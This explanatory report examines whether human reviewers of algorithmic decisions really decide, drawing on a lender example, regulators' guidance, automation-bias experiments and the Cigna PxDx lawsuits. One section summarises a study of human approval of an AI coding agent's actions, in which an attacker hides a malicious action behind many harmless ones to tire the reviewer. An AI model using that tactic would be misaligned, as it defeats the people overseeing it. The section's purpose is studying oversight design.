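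Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and be able to make the decision without it. If one person can't master both the subject and the technology, the AP suggests a team. It acknowledges that people can find it hard to defend their judgement against a score. For example, an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership may start to doubt that impression if software has given the candidate's cover letter a 9.

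The AP's discussion of technology and design covers how a screen can steer its user. A red risk score suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything. Even an alphabetical list can do harm, because people from Amsterdam may be investigated more often than people from Zoetermeer simply for appearing first. An organisation can keep the work from becoming routine by varying how it presents results, or by adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. But the AP warns that a different presentation may lead to a different decision, which would be unfair to the people concerned.

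The process part deals with timing, workload, authority and support. The AP considers it less meaningful for a teacher to check an algorithm's conclusion that a pupil is a "slacker" than to draw a conclusion from the attendance and marks it supplies, though a thorough analysis of a finished output can still count. It also describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person. The manager's authority to correct the system is of little use because the manager has never received instructions for doing so.

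Governance is meant to keep responsibility with the organisation. The AP wants organisations to write down their policy, train reviewers, involve them in the design and test the process with them before it goes live. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that the nearest human operator will absorb the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the AP's summary of responses to its consultation, records the same worry among some respondents, who feared that reviewers would lend a system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account.

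Other respondents objected that nobody can meaningfully review an algorithm that nobody can explain. That seems too strong in the lender's case, since a reviewer can find a missing salary without understanding how the model weighs 300 variables. But it is a good reason to ask reviewers whether the applicant meets the lender's criteria rather than whether the score is right.

The guidance sets no pass mark, and the AP says in the draft that the guidance is not a checklist. A lender could answer all the questions about its interface and still need experiments to find out which of two screens leads to better decisions.

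### What the reviewer should see

At a minimum, the screen should show the reviewer what they would need to reach a different conclusion: the documents, the lender's criteria, anything the applicant has added, and a note of what is missing. A risk score of 0.5 alone is not enough, because the reviewer can't see what it is based on or how other people score. The EDPS recommends showing plain-language reasons and a confidence score, and hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need.

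Giving reasons for a recommendation may not protect people from bad advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 patient descriptions, five with no recommendation and 12 with one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers made a third of the recommendations deliberately poor. They scored each choice from 0 to 1 by comparing it with five experts' ratings.

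| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Good recommendation | 0.384 |
| Poor recommendation | 0.299 |
| Poor recommendation with a simple explanation based on the patient's history | 0.262 |

Poor recommendations made the clinicians' choices significantly worse, but good ones did not significantly improve them. Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with recommendations, almost exactly the same as without them. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation.

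The lowest score came when a poor recommendation arrived with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. Many scoring tools provide a similar list of "main factors". The explanation failed to protect clinicians from the poor recommendation, but the study doesn't prove that it made things worse. Poor recommendations without any explanation scored 0.298, and the difference may be due to chance.

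Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hints, which worked when, for example, they narrowed a long text to one specific thing to look for. For the lender, "No salary found in March or April", with a link to the bank statements for those months, is a better explanation than "irregular income" because the reviewer can check it in seconds.

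More elaborate screens are not necessarily better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. The interface affected how often they followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

### The machine's answer or the reviewer's first

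The designer also has to decide when to reveal the proposal. A reviewer who sees "refuse" first may read the file for confirmation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a strong effect in the mammogram experiment with radiologists. When the suggested classification was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, much as months of sound refusals would give the lender's reviewers.

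One remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that the person has to think. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they clicked to see the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or gave their own answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

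| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion. Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference compared with showing the suggestion at once. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that asking for the reviewer's answer first works better than the other two. Adding a confidence score also made no significant difference, which is a reason not to expect much from the one the EDPS recommends.

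Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers most in need of help. Another review, *Who Does What?*, notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some research, and mentions doctors with "alert fatigue".

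Answering before seeing the AI's answer can also make people reluctant to change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants who had been more confident were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58), even after the analysis controlled for whether the AI was right. This is weak evidence because the study had only 27 participants and the analysis was not planned in advance, but a larger study also suggests this effect.

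*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements, using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. When the AI disagreed with people's initial view, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

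Alternatively, a person and the AI can judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In a simulation that recombined decisions people had made without AI, this method was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

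This result doesn't settle the matter for the lender, because the gain from independent judgements came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, partly because the person breaking the tie rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. People and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult. The lender employs reviewers to catch the 18 wrong refusals, so a method that does better on average by confirming the other 582 could miss more of the wrong ones.

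The lender's queue contains only proposed refusals, so reviewers would know what the model recommended even if the word "refuse" were hidden. The lender could mix in some applications that the model would approve, as the AP suggests doing with people an algorithm has not selected. If these made up a fifth of the queue, reviewers would have 150 more files to read each day. At 7.5 minutes per file, that would require three more people.

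An option that takes less work is to ask the reviewer first for a fact instead of a verdict. The reviewer works out the applicant's average income from the bank statements and enters it before the screen shows the model's figure, and the system flags any difference. This would catch a missed salary even if the reviewer expects to refuse, but it wouldn't catch errors in anything the reviewer didn't have to enter. None of the experiments tested this design, so the lender should try it on old files with known errors before relying on it.

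### What a good sign-off costs

Every refusal now waits for a person, and each precaution makes the wait longer. If entering the income first adds a minute and a half per file, 600 files a day take 15 more hours, or two and a half more reviewers. Staff may also dislike the extra steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier work, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

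Reviewers also have their own biases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges gave weight to irrelevant starting numbers, looked for evidence that confirmed their first view, or treated members of other groups differently. A loan reviewer has less training and less time than a judge. The AP reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation also pointed to selective automation bias, in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people and relies on personal judgement for another. The lender could then treat applicants unequally even if its model did not.

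Reviewers will sometimes stop a sound refusal, which the earlier examples ignored. If they stop 3% of the 582 sound refusals, that is about 17 a day, nearly as many as all the wrong refusals. The harm is smaller if a loan officer then looks at the case, but some applicants will end up with loans they can't repay. Reviewers will also disagree with each other, so an applicant's result may depend on who opens the file. Written criteria reduce this inconsistency but leave less room for the unusual circumstances that justify having a person there, so the lender should let reviewers depart from the criteria if they explain why.

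These costs are a reason to keep the full procedure for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

### One refusal from start to finish

Suppose an applicant asks to borrow €8,000 and repay it at €250 a month. She already pays €470 a month on other debts. Under the lender's criteria, repayments may take up no more than 35% of an applicant's average income over the past six months.

The model proposes a refusal on Monday morning. The system assigns it to a reviewer, Weber, who is ill, and after two hours reassigns it to his substitute, Lind. Lind first sees the bank statements and payslips without the model's figures. She calculates an average income of €1,800, which matches the model's figure, and signs the refusal because repayments of €720 would take up 40% of that income.

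That afternoon, the applicant uploads payslips from a second job that had paid her in cash. Her average income rises to €1,920, which voids Lind's approval, and the model produces a new proposal. Repayments would still take up 37.5% of her income, so Lind signs again.

| Time | State | Who | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Proposed, version 1 | Model | Refuse; score 571, threshold 600; income €1,800 |
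| 09:13 | Assigned | System | To Weber, until 11:13 |
| 11:13 | Expired | System | Not opened |
| 11:13 | Assigned | System | To Lind, as substitute |
| 11:40 | Opened | Lind | Income entered before seeing the proposal: €1,800 |
| 11:48 | Approved, version 1 | Lind | "Repayments 40% of income on six months of statements. No other salary found." |
| 14:20 | Proposed, version 2 | Model | New payslips; approval of version 1 void; refuse; score 584; income €1,920 |
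| 14:21 | Assigned | System | To Lind |
| 15:02 | Opened | Lind | Income entered before seeing the proposal: €1,920 |
| 15:09 | Approved, version 2 | Lind | "Second job counted. Repayments 37.5%, limit 35%. No reason to make an exception." |
| 17:00 | Letter sent | System | Version, approval and Lind's authority checked |

Uber could not produce this kind of evidence about its Kraków team. The income figures and the reasons are better evidence than the times, because Lind had to find them in the documents. If she had overlooked the second job on the new payslips and entered €1,800 again, the system would have shown the difference and prompted her to resolve it before signing.

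The lender can also use the record to write the applicant a useful letter, explaining that her repayments would exceed the limit by 2.5 percentage points and that a loan of €6,400 over the same period would fall just within it. If the lender has missed a third source of income, she will know that the omission matters.

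## Giving reviewers time and testing whether they decide

In the example of the €8,000 loan, Lind spent 15 minutes on her two reviews. The lender doesn't have enough reviewers to spend that long on every file. Suppose better screens cut a careful review from 7.5 minutes to an average of 6. Reviewing 600 refusals a day would then take 60 hours. A reviewer has about 6 working hours a day for files, so the lender would need ten reviewers. It has five, and when one is on leave, the other four have 2.4 minutes per file.

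### Matching the queue to the staff

Ten reviewers is a minimum. If each is away on 15% of working days, the lender must employ 12 to have ten at their desks. Ten reviewers working at full capacity also can't clear a backlog, so if 50 extra refusals arrive on Monday, 50 files will still be waiting on Friday.

The lender should test how long a review takes. It can give reviewers old files with known errors, vary the time allowed, and see when extra time stops helping them find the errors. If the lender instead divides its reviewers' hours by the number of files, it will always conclude that it has enough time, because it has assumed that a review takes whatever time is available.

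Four reviewers can read 240 files a day at 6 minutes each, which leaves the lender with four honest options.

| Option | What it involves with four reviewers |
|---|---|
| More staff | Hiring until ten reviewers are at work each day |
| Fewer cases | Cutting the queue from 600 proposed refusals to 240 |
| Longer waits | Letting the backlog grow by 360 files a day |
| Admitted automation | Telling at least 360 applicants a day that software refused them |

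The lender could reduce the number of cases by asking applicants for missing payslips before the model runs, or by correcting the fault behind a common error. This helps applicants as well as reviewers, but it is unlikely to remove 60% of the queue. Longer waits make sense only for a temporary peak. If the lender admits that its decisions are automated, it needs a legal basis for them, which is easier to find in the UK than in the EU.

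The lender could also leave all 600 files in the queue and accept whatever review four people can give each file in 2.4 minutes. This requires no new staff, delay or awkward announcement, so an organisation can end up doing this without anyone deciding to.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna faces allegations that its doctors spent far less time than that. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". After a patient has had a test, the software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers that test necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

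Former employees said Cigna's medical directors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours if each claim had taken 6 minutes. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

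Formally, this is affirmative approval, since a named and qualified doctor signed every denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denial letters after his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for suspected vitamin D deficiency. The result had confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

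The system's savings depended on quick reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which was less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

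Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. A former medical director, Debbie Day, later alleged that the speed of reviews helped determine raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work, Managed Healthcare Executive reported.

#### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls PxDx a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment. The company says it uses the tool for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims the tool handles, and denies less than 1% of its total claims this way. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. A doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied test. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical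 directors have no incentive to deny claims.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

This reply is partly persuasive. Denying a claim for a $350 test does much less harm than denying an operation, and many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies. But the 94% of claims that the software pays don't need a doctor, and the dispute is about the other 6%. A doctor may well need only a second or two to compare a code with a policy, but the software has already done that. A doctor can add something only by looking beyond the codes, such as at a patient's symptoms, and that takes longer.

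#### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed part of the suit and let the rest continue. California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its medical directors approved or denied each claim. The judge was not persuaded, though he had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true. The patients alleged that the algorithm made the denials and that doctors, who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, could not even oversee it.

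Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx. Cigna produced a sworn statement that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that these three had received none. The three plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence of this. A patient who receives a denial has little chance of finding out how the insurer reached it.

According to Cigna's summary in the scheduling report, the judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients could not show that their plans required Cigna to cover the tests. The two remaining claims therefore depend on how Cigna made its decisions. One is that Cigna breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans, and the other is brought under California's law against unfair competition.

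No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed, arguments over that request will run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, Snyder v. The Cigna Group, is under way in Connecticut.

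#### The state laws that followed

California passed SB 1120, a law on AI in health insurance, in 2024, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The American Medical Association lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas as having acted in 2025. Seven more states followed in 2026, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) gives the starting dates of their laws.

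| State | In effect from |
|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado, Georgia, Utah | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 |

According to RISE Health, these laws share the principle that an algorithm should not have the final word on a denial. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) reports that insurers in Alabama, for example, can't leave a coverage decision to AI alone and must disclose when they use it. But under PxDx, the software never formally had the final word either, because a doctor always signed. Arizona's law is harder to satisfy with a quick signature because it requires a licensed physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", according to Fox News.

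Which systems a law covers also depends on how it defines the technology. Cigna says that PxDx involves no algorithms or AI, so an insurer with a similar system could argue that a law about AI does not apply to it. Maryland avoids this problem by requiring insurers to report each quarter whether they used "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in an adverse decision. None of these phrases sets a minimum review time, and California already required a doctor's decision when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches.

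### When more review catches less

Reviewers may also get worse as the day goes on, even if they have enough time for each file. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for software that decides which of an AI coding agent's actions need a person's approval. Turan collected 125 actions, most deliberately hard to classify, and labelled each one "safe", "needs approval" or "block". Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

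The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, *C*. After that, each additional review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. At the *n*th review, the chance is:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 50 actions, has a 60% chance of catching one at the 70th, and has a 20% chance from the 90th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions the software sent for review.

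| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than letting the lowest-scoring actions go ahead unseen. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. With *C* at 25 and a cautious setting that sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a setting that sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

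The formula assumes the fatigue that produces this result, so, as Turan points out, the result is not evidence about real reviewers. Real people make mistakes even when fresh, and nobody has measured whether their performance falls in this pattern. The model does show how extra review could do harm. Even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, which is better than none, so adding harmless actions makes things worse only if they come before dangerous ones in the queue and tire the reviewer. The lender could therefore put its most doubtful refusals first, when reviewers are fresh, but it would have to check that this doesn't teach them to approve the rest without scrutiny.

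### Time per case

The lender now needs to find out whether its reviewers really decide. Review times are the easiest evidence to collect. A very short review can show that the reviewer didn't decide, because nobody can compare six months of bank statements in ten seconds. Long review times are much weaker evidence that reviewers are deciding.

An average review time can hide very short reviews. Four reviewers who average 2.4 minutes per file might spend that long on every file, or they might sign half the files in ten seconds each and spend more than four and a half minutes on each of the others. The lender should look at the whole distribution, especially the share of reviews too short for anyone to have opened the documents.

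*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes using such records to decide where an AI agent in a financial firm belongs on a scale of independence. A firm could claim the level at which a person approves every material action only if its logs showed substantive approvals, with reviewers taking time over proposals and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If the logs showed reflexive acceptance, the agent would count, regardless of the software's settings, as being at the next level, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when needed. The draft sets no thresholds, so firms and their supervisors would still have to agree on what counts as reflexive.

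### The override rate

The override rate is useful only alongside an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. Suppose the lender's reviewers reject 0.5% of proposed refusals, or 3 a day, while 3% are wrong, or 18 a day. Even if all 3 rejections are correct, the reviewers have caught only one error in six. In general:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

The override rate can therefore be evidence that a review is poor, but it isn't enough to show that the review is good. For example, three lenders with 600 proposed refusals a day could have the same override rate for very different reasons.

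| | Wrong refusals | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate model, careful reviewers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Less accurate model, hurried reviewers | 18 | 3 | 3 | 17% |
| Less accurate model, reviewers who stop the wrong files | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point for managers. An override rate near zero may mean that a system works very well or that people rely on it too much. A high rate may mean that the model is poorly calibrated, the screen is confusing, training is inadequate or the task is too complex for the software.

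Setting a target to raise a low override rate may not improve review. If the lender told its reviewers to override 3% of refusals, they could comply by overriding 18 a day at random. On average, they would catch about half an error a day and stop more than 17 sound refusals. Reviewers who wanted their overrides to be easier to justify would pick borderline applicants, but the software did not necessarily misread those cases.

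Targets can also push the rate down. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. Its internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, the target allowed a difference of less than five hours.

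Poland's employment advisers, who rarely overrode the software's categories, faced similar pressure. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had no clear guidelines on when to override. Their low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the categories were accurate, because an adviser who knew a category was wrong might still have left it unchanged.

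### Seeded errors

Seeded errors measure detection directly. Suppose the lender adds five a day to the queue, taken from old applications that deserved approval, and its reviewers catch 62 of the first 100. Their estimated detection rate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 71%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 100 | 62 | 52% to 71% |
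| 400 | 248 | 57% to 67% |

If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, between 5 and 9 of the 18 wrong refusals still go out each day. The test takes 20 working days at five files a day and uses half an hour of reviewing time daily. If ten reviewers share the 100 files, each sees ten, which is far too few to rank the reviewers, because one who catches six may be better than one who catches eight.

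The lender can also use seeded errors to measure the fatigue that Turan had to assume. It might place 50 in the first half of the shift and 50 in the second. If reviewers catch 36 in the first half and 26 in the second, detection has fallen by 20 percentage points. The confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 39 points, so the lender would have some evidence of fatigue but little idea of how serious it is.

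The result depends on which errors the lender chooses to seed. Reviewers may spot every missing payslip but overlook every misread one, so the seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes. The test can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Seeding too many errors also makes reviewers more alert than usual. Five a day raise the share of wrong refusals in the queue from 3% to 3.8%, which reviewers probably won't notice, but 100 a day would be obvious.

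A reviewer who rejected every file would catch every seeded error, so the lender also has to count how many sound refusals its reviewers stop. It should tell reviewers that the test exists, but not which files are part of it, and use the results first to look for faults in the process. If every reviewer misses the same error, the screen is a more likely cause than carelessness.

### A second review of a sample

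Seeded errors show how reviewers deal with mistakes the lender already knows about. To find others, the lender can have someone else assess a random sample of the approved refusals from scratch, without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. If the first reviewers catch 62% of errors, about 7 in every 600 approved refusals are still wrong. One additional reviewer checking 60 a day would need ten days to get through 600.

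Even a sample of 600 gives only a rough estimate. If the second reviewer finds 7 wrong refusals, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.6% to 2.4%. A small sample can also reassure people without good reason. If the second reviewer checks 100 approved refusals and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, the same as before any human review.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they also catch only 62% of errors, they will find about four of the seven. They may also disagree with a colleague about a file with no clear answer. In Turan's study, a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The lender should have a third person review disagreements before counting them as errors.

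Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over naviHealth's algorithm alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the "90% error rate" in many headlines comes from the reversal rate on appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. The overall error rate may be much lower than 90%, but the reversals are still a good reason to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

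### Deciding without the machine

None of these tests shows how much the proposal itself influences the reviewer. To measure that, the lender has to compare the decisions reviewers make with and without a proposal. It could take 200 old applications from people who met its criteria and divide them at random into two groups of 100. Reviewers would assess one group with no proposal and the other with a wrong proposal to refuse, mixed in with other files so that the pattern isn't obvious.

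Suppose the reviewers approve 80 of 100 applicants when they see no proposal and 50 of 100 when they see a wrong one. The wrong proposal has then led to 30 more incorrect decisions per 100 applicants, with a confidence interval of about 17 to 43. The remedy would be to change what reviewers see and when, rather than to give them more training in reading bank statements. If they approve only 50 in both groups, the reviewers have trouble with the task itself, and hiding the proposal won't help.

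The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, used a comparison of this kind to study discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two systems, one of which they had designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company stated those interests or only implied them.

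Participants in an experiment may behave differently from employees with real applicants. But the result suggests that reviewers with plenty of time could catch most seeded errors, such as missing payslips, and still apply a lender's criteria more generously to some groups than to others. To detect that, the lender would have to compare detection and override rates between groups of applicants, which requires larger samples and sometimes sensitive data. It should also examine its own incentives, because reviewers who believe their employer wants refusals will probably find reasons to refuse.

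### The EDPS checklist

The checklist the EDPS published in May 2026 covers most of these tests, and organisations outside the EU institutions can use it too. Its first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. The second part applies where operators can suspend the system or disregard its decisions, as the lender's reviewers can. The table leaves out the items on screens and authority that the design of the sign-off already covers.

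| Subject | What the EDPS looks for | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | A maximum quota per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions | Cap each reviewer at 60 files a day |
| Training | Practice with known failures, and training on automation bias and ethics, with a course for top management too | Use wrong refusals that reviewers approved in the past |
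| Skills | An up-to-date list of the skills each role needs, and rotation between tasks | Move reviewers between refusals and appeals |
| Measurement | Error detection, override frequency and reaction times, with regular reports to management | Report detection with its confidence interval |
| Attention | Regular injected anomalies, and periodic tests without the system | Seed five errors a day and repeat the comparison each year |
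| Audits | A record of every override, independent audits, and a set sampling rate, for example 10%, covering different outcomes | Review 60 refusals a day and some approvals |
| Failures | An analysis of root causes, and a new look at human oversight whenever the system changes | Repeat the tests after every update to the model |
| People affected | Accessible appeals, with feedback that leads to changes in the system | Correct the fault behind repeated successful appeals |

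The EDPS describes the checklist as a way to find gaps, not as a formal test of compliance. Many items concern whether a measure exists rather than how well it works. The lender could tick "maximum workload quota" with a quota of 150 files, which leaves 2.4 minutes each, and the item on error detection with a detection rate of 10%. It would have to set its own thresholds and record why it chose them.

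Some measures could also backfire. The EDPS wants organisations to record operators' average reaction time, and Cigna's scorecards tracked how much work its doctors completed. Such tracking can protect people if managers treat very fast reviews as a warning sign, but it could do harm if they reward them. Tracking the override rate could also backfire if the rate becomes a target.

DLA Piper suggests using the checklist before buying software. A buyer can ask whether the logs will record each override and the reason for it, who may pause the system and how quickly, and how updates will affect reviewers' training. These questions are easier to settle before signing the contract. The buyer still decides how many files each reviewer gets, even if the supplier provides an override button.

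The EDPS also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before putting it into use. The EDPS doesn't define "frequent". It's unclear whether the lender's system needs intervention frequently, because 97% of its proposals are correct but the other 3% amount to 18 wrongly refused people every day.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

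Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to algorithms too often and override them at the wrong moments. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to use faulty or controversial algorithms, since officials can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. In Green's view, this gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the people overseeing the algorithms.

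Green therefore wants to shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency should need democratic approval before going ahead.

The EDPS shares some of this concern and warns that organisations may skip thorough testing because they expect people to catch any defects. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The suppliers relied on doctors to notice unsuitable recommendations, but according to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge them. The lender could make the same mistake. If a third of its wrong refusals come from payslips that the software misreads, it should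 correct the software, but having reviewers makes that seem less urgent.

One possible reply from defenders of oversight rules is that the evidence mostly concerns people with too little time, information or authority, so it supports better oversight rather than less. The EDPS takes roughly this position. It treats oversight as one safeguard among several and adopts four conditions for effective oversight: operators need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit their role. Green could answer that organisations seldom meet all four, and that in the cognitive forcing experiment, people with ample time and no employer to please still followed wrong advice about half the time.

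Another reply is that approving a system in advance doesn't correct individual mistakes. Even if a public review established that a model is 97% accurate, it wouldn't reveal that one applicant's second salary is missing from the file. Human reviewers sometimes catch such errors. Michigan later reversed a much smaller share of its investigators' fraud findings than of its computer system's. The investigators' cases may have been different, but the comparison doesn't support removing people from the process.

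Oversight rules can also help people challenge a system in court. Cigna's patients could base part of their case on the speed of its reviews because California law required a qualified professional to make the decision. Without that rule, 1.2-second reviews would have been embarrassing but might not have broken any law. This weakens the claim that such rules only provide cover. However, the patients depended on journalists to find the figure, and they still have no judgment more than three years after they sued.

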